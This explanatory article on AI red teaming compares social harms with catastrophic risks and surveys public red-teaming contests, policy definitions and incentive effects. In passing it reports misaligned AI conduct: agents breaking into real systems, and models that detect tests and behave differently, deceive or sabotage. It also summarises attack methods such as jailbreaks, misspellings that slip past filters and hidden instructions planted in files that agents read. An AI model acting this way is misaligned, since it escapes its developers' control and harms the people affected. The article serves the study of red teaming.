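# Trade-offs when one red team must cover both social harms and catastrophic risks

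## What is an AI red team, and what are the two kinds of risk it may have to cover?

An AI red team tests an AI system by trying to make it fail, so that its developers can fix the failure or weigh it before release. People or programs can do this structured testing, which is called red teaming. To test a chatbot, a tester learns what the model should refuse, writes a prompt that might get the model to comply anyway, reads the reply, and tries again with different wording or a different cover story. Some teams look for everyday social harms, such as racist answers or false medical advice. Others look for catastrophic risks, such as help with building a biological weapon or signs that a model will act against its developers. Some teams must cover both with one staff and one budget.

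### From war games to chatbots

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) follows the security analyst Micah Zenko in tracing red teaming to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic Church set up a "Devil's Advocate" to argue against candidates for sainthood. The name came from the American military. By the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), it was using a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team to represent the United States. Computer security then borrowed the term for a team that breaks into its client's network, with permission, to learn what a real intruder could reach.

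Security testers also have established practices that AI testers mostly still lack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) lists rules of engagement (what the testers may attack, and how), coordinated disclosure of flaws, libraries of tools, and structured threat modelling. A threat model is a statement of who might cause a harm, how, and with what result. A bank's threat model can be short, such as a criminal gang using a stolen password to get into customers' accounts. But for a chatbot that anyone can open, the "attacker" may be a terrorist, a bored schoolchild, or someone in distress who isn't attacking anything. Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises, on systems such as Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4, and found that broad targets like "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones like risks to national security.

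*Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, divides a red-teaming exercise into four steps: set up the team and its objectives, write attack prompts and enter them, analyse the outputs, then act on the findings and perhaps publish them. In its example, a social media company is about to add a chatbot that generates images and video and that children will probably use. The testers study past incidents and ask civil society groups how children come across pornography online. They use this research to write prompts, and find that deliberate misspellings get past the filter. The company then extends its list of prohibited prompts.

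Unlike a red team, a benchmark puts one fixed list of prompts to every model and scores the answers automatically, so that anyone can compare the results. The industry group MLCommons released a trial safety benchmark in April 2024 with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. A red team gives up that comparability by changing its prompts as it goes to test whatever seems weak, which means it can find failures that nobody thought to put on a list.

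An audit checks whether a system meets the requirements of an agreed framework, a definition close to the wording in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions*. Feffer and colleagues pass on a warning from the security researchers Wood and Duggan that organisations may share less about their weak points if they mistake a red team for auditors. A red team also cannot certify that a system is safe. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that testers can prove that a weakness exists but never that none does, yet people often take news of a red-team exercise as a guarantee.

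### The official definition, and what became of it

The best-known official definition comes from Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed that October. It describes AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", most often done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Its examples of flaws include "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system". The term therefore covered both a biased answer about a job applicant and a recipe for nerve gas, without ranking them. Elsewhere, the order lists fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation as "societal harms". It also singles out models that could make it much easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, automate powerful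 cyberattacks, or evade human control. Red teams in security traditionally imitate an attacker, but testers under the order did not necessarily have to attack anything. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out how far the order went beyond that tradition in *AI hacking in the White House's executive order*.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The definitions section of the order that followed covers only "artificial intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025).

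No single official definition has replaced the revoked order's in the United States. The closest is a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The entry, *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, repeats the opening sentence of the order's definition but omits its examples, including discrimination and misuse. The wording comes from guidance for software developers, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). The entry has limited standing because NIST's *Glossary*, updated in November 2026, carries a notice that readers should not generally treat its entries as "official" or "preferred".

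Other bodies define red teaming differently or not at all. The US military's Chief Digital and AI Office calls it an "evolving term" and still cites the revoked order for it. *AI Red Teaming*, published by the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in November 2024, limits the phrase to "third-party" evaluation, which on a strict reading would exclude developers' in-house teams. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up tests of models' cyber capabilities without defining red teaming. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework that August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from February,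 uses the phrase "structured adversarial testing efforts" but names no harms. An ISO/IEC international specification will include definitions, but *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, still lists it as a project. For now, whoever commissions a red team decides what it must look for.

### Two kinds of risk

Social harms are harms to people or groups from ordinary use or common abuse of AI. They include bias, harassment, false information, loss of privacy, and psychological harm. Catastrophic risks are risks of mass casualties or comparably severe damage. They arise through severe misuse or misalignment. Severe misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause grave harm, such as by building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend.

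Any cut-off for "catastrophic" is partly arbitrary, but legislators have begun to propose numbers. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

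| | Social harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| How often they occur | Constantly, in ordinary use | Rarely; the worst outcomes not yet |
| How bad one case is | From an insult to a death, usually for one person or group | Many deaths, or damage on a national scale |
| Whether the user means harm | Often not | Yes in severe misuse; not necessarily in misalignment |
| Who can recognise the failure | Often the people it affects | Often only specialists |
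| Whether anyone has suffered it | Yes, routinely | Smaller incidents, yes; no publicly known mass-casualty case |

The table simplifies both kinds of risk. A social harm can look trivial in a transcript and still cost somebody money. Gillespie and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada was liable for a false statement by its customer-service chatbot. People can also fail to recognise such harms. Gillespie and colleagues recall that early social media platforms relied on their own engineers to judge content, and often underestimated what women and racial and sexual minorities faced. With a weapons question, the obstacle is technical, because only a biologist may be able to tell a working laboratory protocol from a fluent but useless one.

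The two kinds of risk are also measured differently. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour, so 30 slurs from 1,000 hostile prompts make a rate of 3%. This suits frequent failures but can mislead when an attacker needs to succeed only once. For weapons and hacking, testers more often want to know the uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with other tools alone. Measuring uplift requires a comparison, for example between a group with the model and a group with only a search engine. CSET adds that uplift in cybersecurity depends partly on the attacker's skill and on the network under attack, and that tests of the model alone cannot capture the network. Uplift results can inform a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards.

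### Cases that cross the line

Fraud can be a social harm or a catastrophic risk, depending on its scale and the model's autonomy, even if the deception is the same. The 2023 order lists fraud beside bias, and using a cloned voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings is a social harm. The FRONTIER Act treats theft "by false pretense" as catastrophic when a model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident causes more than $1 billion in losses.

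Child sexual abuse material is hard to classify for other reasons. It resembles severe misuse because the harm to each child is grave and the user usually intends it, but it doesn't cause mass casualties. It is also hard to test for in the usual way. Ofcom reported in July 2024 that offenders had already used generative AI to make such material, and that UK law made it a crime for firms to produce it even to test their own systems. A team that covers this material therefore first needs legal advice and indirect tests.

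Mass persuasion is harder to classify. A single false article is an everyday harm, but a model that shifted the opinions of millions could do far greater damage. It might do so without deaths, property damage or any single incident, and the FRONTIER Act's list of routes doesn't cover it. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a 2025 Senate bill drew the boundary differently, using one defined term for loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries and serious erosions of civil liberties.

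Chatbot replies to people at risk of self-harm could cause many deaths even if dangerous replies are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot has a billion users, that one in 100,000 of them gets a dangerous reply during a crisis, and that one in 100 of those people dies as a result. That makes 10,000 dangerous replies and 100 deaths, twice the bill's cut-off of 50. Yet the deaths would come one at a time, in separate conversations, so they would not count as a catastrophe under the bill. A red team that reads transcripts one by one is rather likely to judge severity by the single case and miss the total harm.

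AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, have broken into real systems. In September 2026 CBS News covered the fourth hacking incident that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had disclosed. A break-in by an agent may do little damage, far below the FRONTIER Act's cut-off for a catastrophe. It is misuse if a user ordered it. Otherwise it is misalignment, however small the damage, because the agent used means that its developers and users did not intend. The bill covers such cases under a separate term, "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a model even if nobody is harmed.

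Hacking incidents of this sort also show why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor names for the two kinds of risk, because they wrongly suggest that catastrophic risks can wait. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the International AI Safety Report 2026, describes underground markets that already sell ready-made AI attack tools, and models that can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. The report, as quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, also finds that AI systems can lower the expertise needed for biological and chemical weapons. Several major developers added safeguards in 2025 to prevent such help. The mass-casualty outcome is still hypothetical, but the capabilities that could lead to it are a current concern. Some social harms, such as a slow loss of trust in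 what people read, may take longer to appear than a cyberattack.

### What a combined mandate divides

A red team has a combined mandate when it must cover both social harms and catastrophic risks. Microsoft, for example, gives one team both jobs. No study has directly compared a combined team with separate teams, so arguments about combined mandates rely on experiments that address parts of the question, records of particular exercises, and reasoning about the resources the two jobs share.

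The two kinds of risk compete most plainly for testers' time. A tester who spends an afternoon on conversations about eating disorders can't spend it on malware, and people cannot do either well when rushed. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdworkers and members of the public usually had strict time limits, while subject experts had fewer restrictions on time and computing power.

Spending is divided the same way, but outsiders cannot easily work out how much a company spends on each kind of risk when one team covers both. Feffer and colleagues report that developers usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what teams of experts cost. Gillespie and colleagues add that companies often compensate outside experts with software credits, job prospects or prestige instead of cash.

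Access before release is even scarcer. Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary government access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and a company's own team may face an equally firm launch date. The two jobs may also require different versions of the model. Testers may want a version without safety guardrails to learn how much a model could help someone build a weapon, and experts sometimes get such versions. But they need the finished product, including its filters, to learn how the model responds to a distressed teenager, and that version tends to be ready last.

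Finally, somebody has to fix what the testers find. Feffer and colleagues include who is responsible for the fixes, and how their success will be checked, among the questions to ask of any exercise. Ofcom advises companies to keep the option of cancelling a launch if the weaknesses are too great. When one team covers both kinds of risk, reports about slurs, suicide and pathogens may reach the same few engineers and managers in the same week, and fixing one problem can delay fixing another even when the testing budget was ample for both.

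## What have public red-teaming events covered, and what have they missed?

Since 2023, organisers of public red-teaming events have invited hundreds or thousands of outsiders to attack AI models, usually with a list of tasks and a prize. Most have focused on social harms and ordinary security failures. A few prize contests have included weapons questions or deceptive models, but none of the events described here measured uplift.

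### Fifty minutes and 21 tasks

The first large event was the Generative Red Team Challenge, held in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, organised it with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. According to their press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part and exchanged 164,208 messages, slightly fewer than the headline figure. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models.

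Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to try as many of 21 tasks as possible, without knowing which company had built the model. People could come back for more sessions, and the winner, a Stanford student, entered five times, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers also recruited beyond the usual hacking crowd. They sponsored 220 community college students and others from 18 states, and a partner group brought more than 60 Black and Brown residents of the historic Greenwood district.

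The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the text of every task. In eight, participants had to get the model to make false or contradictory statements, on subjects from arithmetic to US law. In others, they had to get it to produce stereotypes, excuse human rights abuses, reveal a hidden credit card number, give bad security advice, or claim to be human. None concerned CBRN weapons or misalignment. The closest were a request for instructions on spying on someone and a role-play in which the model was a company's systems administrator and had to resist giving the tester extra powers. One task required only "a harmful response" obtained by a new technique, so a participant could have chosen a weapons question, though the wording did not suggest it.

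Mislove, an official at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the organisers based the event on the risks in two documents, the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and its AI Risk Management Framework. The slides match each task to principles from the Blueprint, such as privacy and protection from algorithmic discrimination. Because the tasks followed from this brief, the event provides no evidence of how well the 2023 models resisted requests for help with weapons.

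The organisers published their results in April 2024. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) gives the overall success rate as 15.5%, or 2,702 of 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted only 6,384 conversations for grading, and the judges accepted 2,702 of those, or 42.3%. The slides give this rate as 45.39%, which doesn't match their own totals. The success rates ITPro Today reported for individual tasks are also percentages of submissions.

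| Task | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invent a place | 1,069 | 61% |
| Reveal a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| Grant administrator access | 1,378 | More than half |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
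| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

Participants found it much easier to get false statements from the chatbots than vicious ones. The best-known tricks did badly. Axios reported that all 580 attempts to make a model disregard its earlier instructions failed. Questions that rested on a false assumption worked far better. After a participant wrongly called Qatar the world's biggest producer of iron ore, one chatbot described the country's large reserves. ITPro Today reports no malicious intent behind errors like this, and an ordinary user could cause them by accident. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the results and head of Humane Intelligence, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate hacks and more about chatbots that confirm what users already believe.

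Acceptance rates for bias submissions are harder to interpret because they depend on the judges as well as the models. A low rate can result from strong safeguards, weak submissions or strict judging. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a participant who got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions, and the judges disagreed on whether this counted.

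The data also can't support a ranking of developers. According to the summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), the dataset does not label models by company. CyberScoop did report that at least one model had few or no safeguards, and that NVIDIA's had more protection than others. The organisers needed White House help to persuade the developers to take part, and one organiser, Sven Cattell, told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like".

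The same summary describes data on this scale as useful for finding "systemic, vs low-likelihood, harms". That seems right, because a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would have had only about a one-in-six chance of appearing in 17,469 conversations, even if all of them had been about the relevant subject.

### From bad answers to documented flaws

The organisers set a harder task in 2024. At Generative Red Team 2, during DEF CON 32, everyone tested the same system, which combined OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with WildGuard, a second model meant to catch harmful requests and replies. Participants had to show that the system departed from its model card, a public document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains that they had to prove their inputs were statistically likely to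 produce bad outputs, so one bad answer was no longer enough.

McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that 495 people wrote 200 flaw reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a possible $10,000. The panel sent most reports back at the first check, usually because they showed a known weakness once without establishing a pattern. Some participants were unhappy about this, so the panel began to pay $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for proof of a systematic failure. It then received so many jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards by disguising what the user wants, that it stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer adapted to each rule change and earned $2,350.

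The new format probably changed who took part, although the evidence is thin. A beginner in 2023 could score within minutes, but participants in 2024 had to gather repeated trials and write an argument. McGregor and colleagues describe the 2024 hackers as a fairly uniform group, and think this uniformity is partly why the panel could judge everything it received. Participation fell from 2,244 people to 495, but this may be due as much to the loss of White House publicity and famous chatbots as to the harder task.

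The findings changed more clearly between 2023 and 2024. The 2023 event produced thousands of bad outputs from eight developers' models, across 21 topics. In 2024 the reports led to corrections in one model's documentation and revealed jailbreaks its safety team had not accounted for. While processing the reports, the panel also found a fault in its own set-up. When WildGuard flagged a harmful request, OLMo only received an instruction to refuse, and it sometimes answered anyway. The organisers had expected a stricter setting.

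The 2024 event also came closer to a combined mandate. Farley recalls in *GRT2 Review* that the website offered four categories: harmful language, malicious use, misinformation and privacy. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a CSET researcher, covered both ends of that range, as he describes in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. He earned his first bounty by getting the model to describe a bioterror attack. He then won the grand prize for the best single submission with 20 prompts about nonexistent legal documents, which the model discussed as if they were real. The developers added a warning about professional advice to the model card.

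The order of those prizes doesn't seem to match the severity of the findings because the judges were grading departures from the documentation. AI Village's *Rubric* defines a report's significance by whether it states a violation of the model card. The false legal advice showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole class of uses. A combined team that copied this rubric would need a separate way to rank findings by how much damage they could do.

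### Narrower briefs

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), by contrast, covered only one social harm, cultural bias, in its exercise with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024 (IMDA, *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2025). The 54 in-person testers came from nine Asia-Pacific countries and were experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Another 308 people took part online over 12 days.

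Before testing any models, the experts met in online workshops and voted on which biases mattered most in their countries. Indian participants ranked caste first. IMDA had started the discussion with a benchmark that reflects biases in the United States and has no category for caste. Vietnamese participants raised prejudice against young people, whereas concerns about age bias usually focus on older people. The workshops determined much of what the testers then looked for, but a general-purpose team with a long list of harms could easily have skipped them.

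IMDA asked testers to behave like ordinary users and gave more points for using fewer prompts, partly because it wanted to build a benchmark from the results. Annotators counted 1,335 of the 2,209 responses flagged by in-person testers as successes, and 86.1% of these took a single prompt. Regional languages produced 69.4% of the successes and English 30.6%. These shares are not failure rates, and IMDA notes that they partly reflect which languages the testers spoke best. Each country had only one annotator for its own language, so nobody could measure how often annotators disagreed.

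IMDA's second exercise, in January 2026, tested whether AI applications leaked confidential data instead of testing for bias. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes more than 80 invited testers from 14 countries, who had three hours to extract hidden pieces of text from seven simulated applications in English and again in a regional language. An attack succeeded only if it extracted the text, so there was no need to argue about what counts as harm. Attacks that exploited how a model breaks up text succeeded 21.59% of the time in English and 52.54% in regional languages, while attacks that relied on social or cultural cues succeeded 37.56% of the time in English and 26.26% in regional languages. Only six people solved every challenge in both languages.

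Humane Intelligence also worked with NIST on a US exercise in autumn 2024. Members of the public could enter an online qualifying round, and those who passed went on to a two-day contest at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The brief drew on NIST's list of generative-AI risks, which includes CBRN information as well as bias and false information, so its stated scope was the closest of these events to a combined mandate. Wired reported in August 2025 that the teams had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that NIST had not published the results. A breakdown by type of harm would have shown how testers with such a list spent their two days.

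### What an hour can test

Short open sessions suit failures that an ordinary person can both provoke and recognise. CyberScoop reported that an 11-year-old at DEF CON had got an AI model to give detailed directions to a volcano that does not exist. He needed no training to do this and no expert to confirm that he had succeeded.

Personal experience can also substitute for technical skill. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 members of stereotyped groups made 82 attempts to draw harmful replies from language models in 45-minute sessions. Of these attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The work was still hard on participants, who rated effort as the heaviest of six kinds of workload, and one asked to stop ten minutes early.

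An hour is less useful against a strong safeguard. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses attempts on Crucible, an online platform for AI security challenges, which the organisers also used at DEF CON in 2024. Only 1.97% of queries succeeded, yet users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on. The hardest challenge received 55,201 attempts, of which 0.03% succeeded. Even with unlimited time, 41.1% of users never solved anything, so extra hours help mainly those who have some skill or acquire it.

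A ten-day contest in September 2025 had a similar pattern. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the 217 active participants solved the introductory task and about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. With only the first task, the organisers would have learned almost nothing about the difference between a casual user and a capable attacker.

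The open format also suits specialist tests badly because somebody has to judge the answers. The 2024 DEF CON panel included researchers in AI safety, computer security and law, but still had to look up whether a chemical formula was for something dangerous or illegal. On the second day it began requiring reports in English because it struggled to grade replies in languages such as Japanese and Korean. McGregor and colleagues advise any organisation that can't judge reports about a particular use of its model to consider prohibiting that use. This is sensible for legal advice, but making biological weapons is already a forbidden use, and the developer still needs to know whether the model can help with it.

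UK law rules out other tests altogether, such as attempts to generate child sexual abuse material.

In a typical contest, participants try to make the model misbehave, but a developer worried about misalignment also wants to know how the model behaves when nobody is trying to provoke it. An agent may take an improper shortcut six hours into a coding job, or behave well only because it has detected that it is being tested. A participant who types prompts for 50 minutes is unlikely to see either. If the model claims to have secret plans, the participant may be unable to tell whether it is just playing along.

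### Contests with larger prizes

Organisers have got round some of these limits with money and time. The best examples come from Gray Swan, an American AI security company that runs an online testing platform called the Arena. According to Gray Swan, its first contest, in September and October 2024, offered $40,000 and attracted 631 participants, who made about 100,000 attempts on 25 models. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024), which announced the contest, invited participants to obtain outputs such as "a bomb recipe or a fake news article". One public contest could therefore include both an everyday harm and a dangerous one, at least as jailbreak targets.

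The next large contest tested agents. Between March 8 and April 6, 2025, participants tried to make 22 models break rules while acting as assistants with simulated tools. They might hide an instruction in a file that the model would read, or persuade the model to reveal a secret. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, helped calibrate the automatic judging and reviewed appeals by hand. Every model failed many times, with attack success rates ranging from 1.47% to 6.49%.

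The $171,800 in prize money seems to have encouraged participants to persist. *Agent Red-Teaming* (Croft) reports nearly 2,000 participants. The top five tied with 924 separate breaks each, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) adds that 15% to 50% of attacks also worked on other models, so a skilled entrant's discovery often exposed a weakness in several developers' models.

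NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation joined Gray Swan, the UK institute and several developers to analyse data from a large public contest. The center reasons that human competitors, like real attackers, keep looking for new methods and adapt them to a particular defence.

Some organisers have also offered prizes for finding signs of misalignment. In May 2025 Gray Swan announced a $20,000 contest on deception in models' written reasoning, set in catastrophic scenarios. OpenAI followed that August with a $500,000 challenge on gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone could download and run. The brief included deception, sabotage and behaviour that changes when a model recognises a test. Entrants could work on their own machines for days and submitted written findings to a panel. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, by ndurner, describes a closing symposium where the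 winners presented their work. ndurner's favourite entry got past the rules that determine whose instructions the model should obey. That is a serious security failure, but an attacker caused it, so it reveals little about what the model would do on its own.

Gray Swan's *Latest News* for March 2026 summarises a contest on hidden instructions in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and attackers again broke every model. In October, Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge with several leading developers, on a redesigned platform meant for "people of all backgrounds". It is unclear whether a prize that large can attract newcomers without the same small group of experts winning most of it.

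| Event | Who could enter | Time per person | Harms in scope | How judges decided | What organisers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 31, 2023 | Conference visitors and sponsored guests | 50 minutes a session | False information, bias, privacy, security | Human judges, task by task | Report and conversation data |
| DEF CON 32, 2024 | Conference visitors | Up to two days | Any departure from the model card | Expert panel, with evidence of a pattern for larger prizes | Paper and revised model card |
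| Gray Swan jailbreaks, 2024 | Anyone, online | Self-paced over weeks | Harmful outputs, from fake news to bombs | Whether the model produced the forbidden output | Totals |
| NIST and Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Public qualifying round, then finalists | Two days for finalists | NIST's list, including CBRN information | Against NIST's risk categories | No official results by August 2025 |
| Singapore, 2024 | Invited experts, then vetted online entrants | Half a day, or 12 days online | Cultural bias | Trained annotators | Full report and testers' guide |
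| Gray Swan agents, 2025 | Anyone, online | Self-paced over a month | Rule-breaking by agents | Automatic judging, with human appeals | Rates by model; full data for sponsoring developers |
| OpenAI open model, 2025 | Anyone, online | Self-paced over weeks | Deception, sabotage and related failures | Expert panel | Winners' write-ups |
| Singapore, 2026 | Invited testers | Three hours | Data leakage | Whether the tester found the hidden text | Full report |
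| Gray Swan hidden instructions, results March 2026 | Online entrants | Self-paced | Hijacking of agents | Whether the attack took effect | Summary of results |

The larger contests are good evidence that open events can attract people able to defeat serious safeguards, but much weaker evidence about severe misuse. To win his bounty in 2024, Shea-Blymyer had to show that OLMo answered a question about bioterror that it should have refused. The rules did not require evidence that the answer would have worked or given an attacker any uplift, and a leaderboard can't provide it.

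## Does a broad brief pull testers' attention toward one kind of harm?

A broad brief can pull testers' attention toward one kind of harm, but no study found so far has given testers a combined brief and recorded how they divided their time. Debate on the question often conflates three claims: that instructions steer what testers find, that incentives steer what they work on, and that public talk of extreme risk reduces concern for present harm. The claim about instructions has experimental support, though only from automated attackers. The claim about incentives relies mainly on economic theory and interviews. Survey experiments have mostly contradicted the claim about public talk, but they measured opinions, not how red teams spend their time.

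### What instructions change

Instructions can exclude some harms before testing starts, as the 2023 DEF CON task list did by leaving out CBRN weapons. Wording can also have subtler effects, as Feffer, Qian and colleagues found in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. Some named one field, such as medicine, while others asked for any harmful behaviour, and some never explained what counted as harmful.

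Even an open brief can contain hints about where to look. Anthropic once told crowdworkers to make an AI assistant "behave badly" and encouraged them to invent their own topics, but it also suggested four of its own. These included stereotypes about other cultures and instructions for robbing a bank, but none concerned mass-casualty weapons.

Feffer and colleagues' experiment used that brief and four others written for human testers, from Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each brief to name one of three harms at one of three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version used only that label, the next specified loss of life, and the most detailed added the example of instructions for making the poison ricin at home.

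An attacking model then wrote 100 prompts from each set, and a standard program refined them against five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Of the 22,500 resulting attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and scores of 6 or more counted as successes.

| Harm named in the brief | Broad label | Narrower label | Narrower label with an example |
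|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed briefs did not reliably help the attacker. Success rates for autonomy and physical harm fell as the briefs became more specific. Only the rate for psychological harm recovered when the brief included an example, which was a question about self-harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, the success rate for physical harm fell from 13.9% with the broad label to 5.3% with the ricin example. Feffer and colleagues attribute this drop to the model's guardrails, which refuse explicit requests about severe harms but can miss vaguer ones.

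A team with a vague brief may record more successes partly because its testers can avoid the best-guarded subjects. The success rate would not show this, since each success counts equally, no matter how much damage it could do.

Feffer and colleagues also estimated that a typical change in the named harm shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of model. If 15% of attacks initially succeeded, increases of that size would raise the rate to about 18% and 19%, respectively. They conclude that the focus of an exercise matters nearly as much as the system under test. A report that lists few harms of one kind is therefore evidence about the instructions as well as the model.

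That comparison depends heavily on the choice of models. All five came from just two families, Mistral and GLM. When the researchers added a proprietary frontier model that resisted attacks much better, results varied much more between models. By the same calculation, a typical change of model then shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 5.7, enough to cut a 15% success rate to 3%. The instructions' effects kept the same direction, but the choice of harm now looks much less important than the choice of model.

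Examples and definitions also seemed to matter. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the brief gave examples, compared with 14.4% when it didn't. They succeeded less often when the brief defined the harm, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%. A combined brief that gave examples of biased replies but only a definition of weapons risk might skew the results toward biased replies. The evidence is weak because only two of the five original briefs had examples, only two had definitions, and the briefs differed in many other ways.

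The category of autonomy here refers to people's ability and right to make decisions and to control their identity and work, although in AI safety the word often refers to a model acting without human control. The narrower label was copyright loss, and the example was a request for a long passage from the novel *Snow Crash*. The experiment therefore didn't cover misalignment, and the ricin example was the closest it came to a catastrophic risk.

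It also did not test a combined brief. Each set of instructions named one harm, so the attacker never had to choose between two and wrote 100 prompts on each subject. A human tester might find one subject dull, avoid another as upsetting, or run out of time. Records from the 2024 exercise by NIST and Humane Intelligence, whose list covered both kinds of risk, might show how testers chose between them, if NIST released the records.

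### What rewards change

Testers also favour work that earns them money or approval. When $50 payments drew many jailbreaks at DEF CON in 2024, the organisers could change the rules overnight because they could see the submissions. An employer may not notice that a reward has distorted the work, especially if the neglected part is hard to observe.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an economics paper, is the standard account of this problem. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents prefer a fixed wage because they expect teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the opponents can be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to pay.

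The same reasoning applies to a red team with two jobs. Suppose a tester earns a fixed salary for a 40-hour week and finds both jobs equally tiring. If her manager asks her to spend 20 hours collecting abusive replies and 20 hours investigating whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen, she has no reason to object, because both jobs pay the same.

The company then offers $10 for each abusive reply, and she finds two an hour. An hour on abuse now earns her $20 more than an hour on pathogens, so if she cares only about pay, she spends all 40 hours on abuse. The weekly count of abusive replies doubles from 40 to 80, which looks like progress, but the pathogen work stops. The company could offer a bonus for pathogen work only if it could measure that work. If she found nothing in a month, her manager could not easily tell whether she had investigated carefully or not at all.

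Most people would not switch so completely. Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out the best bonus for someone who continues to do some of each job, when the employer can measure only one of them:

best bonus = (B₁ − d × B₂) / (1 + r × σ² × k)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured job, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured one. The term d is how much effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured job for each unit added to the measured one. In the denominator, r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the random error in the measurement, and k is how much the bonus must rise to get one more unit of effort.

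If each extra hour on abuse takes a full hour from pathogens, d is 1. If the two hours are also equally valuable, the numerator is zero, so the best bonus is zero however accurately the company counts abusive replies. If the pathogen hour is worth more, the best bonus is negative, which means the company would do better to discourage the work it can count.

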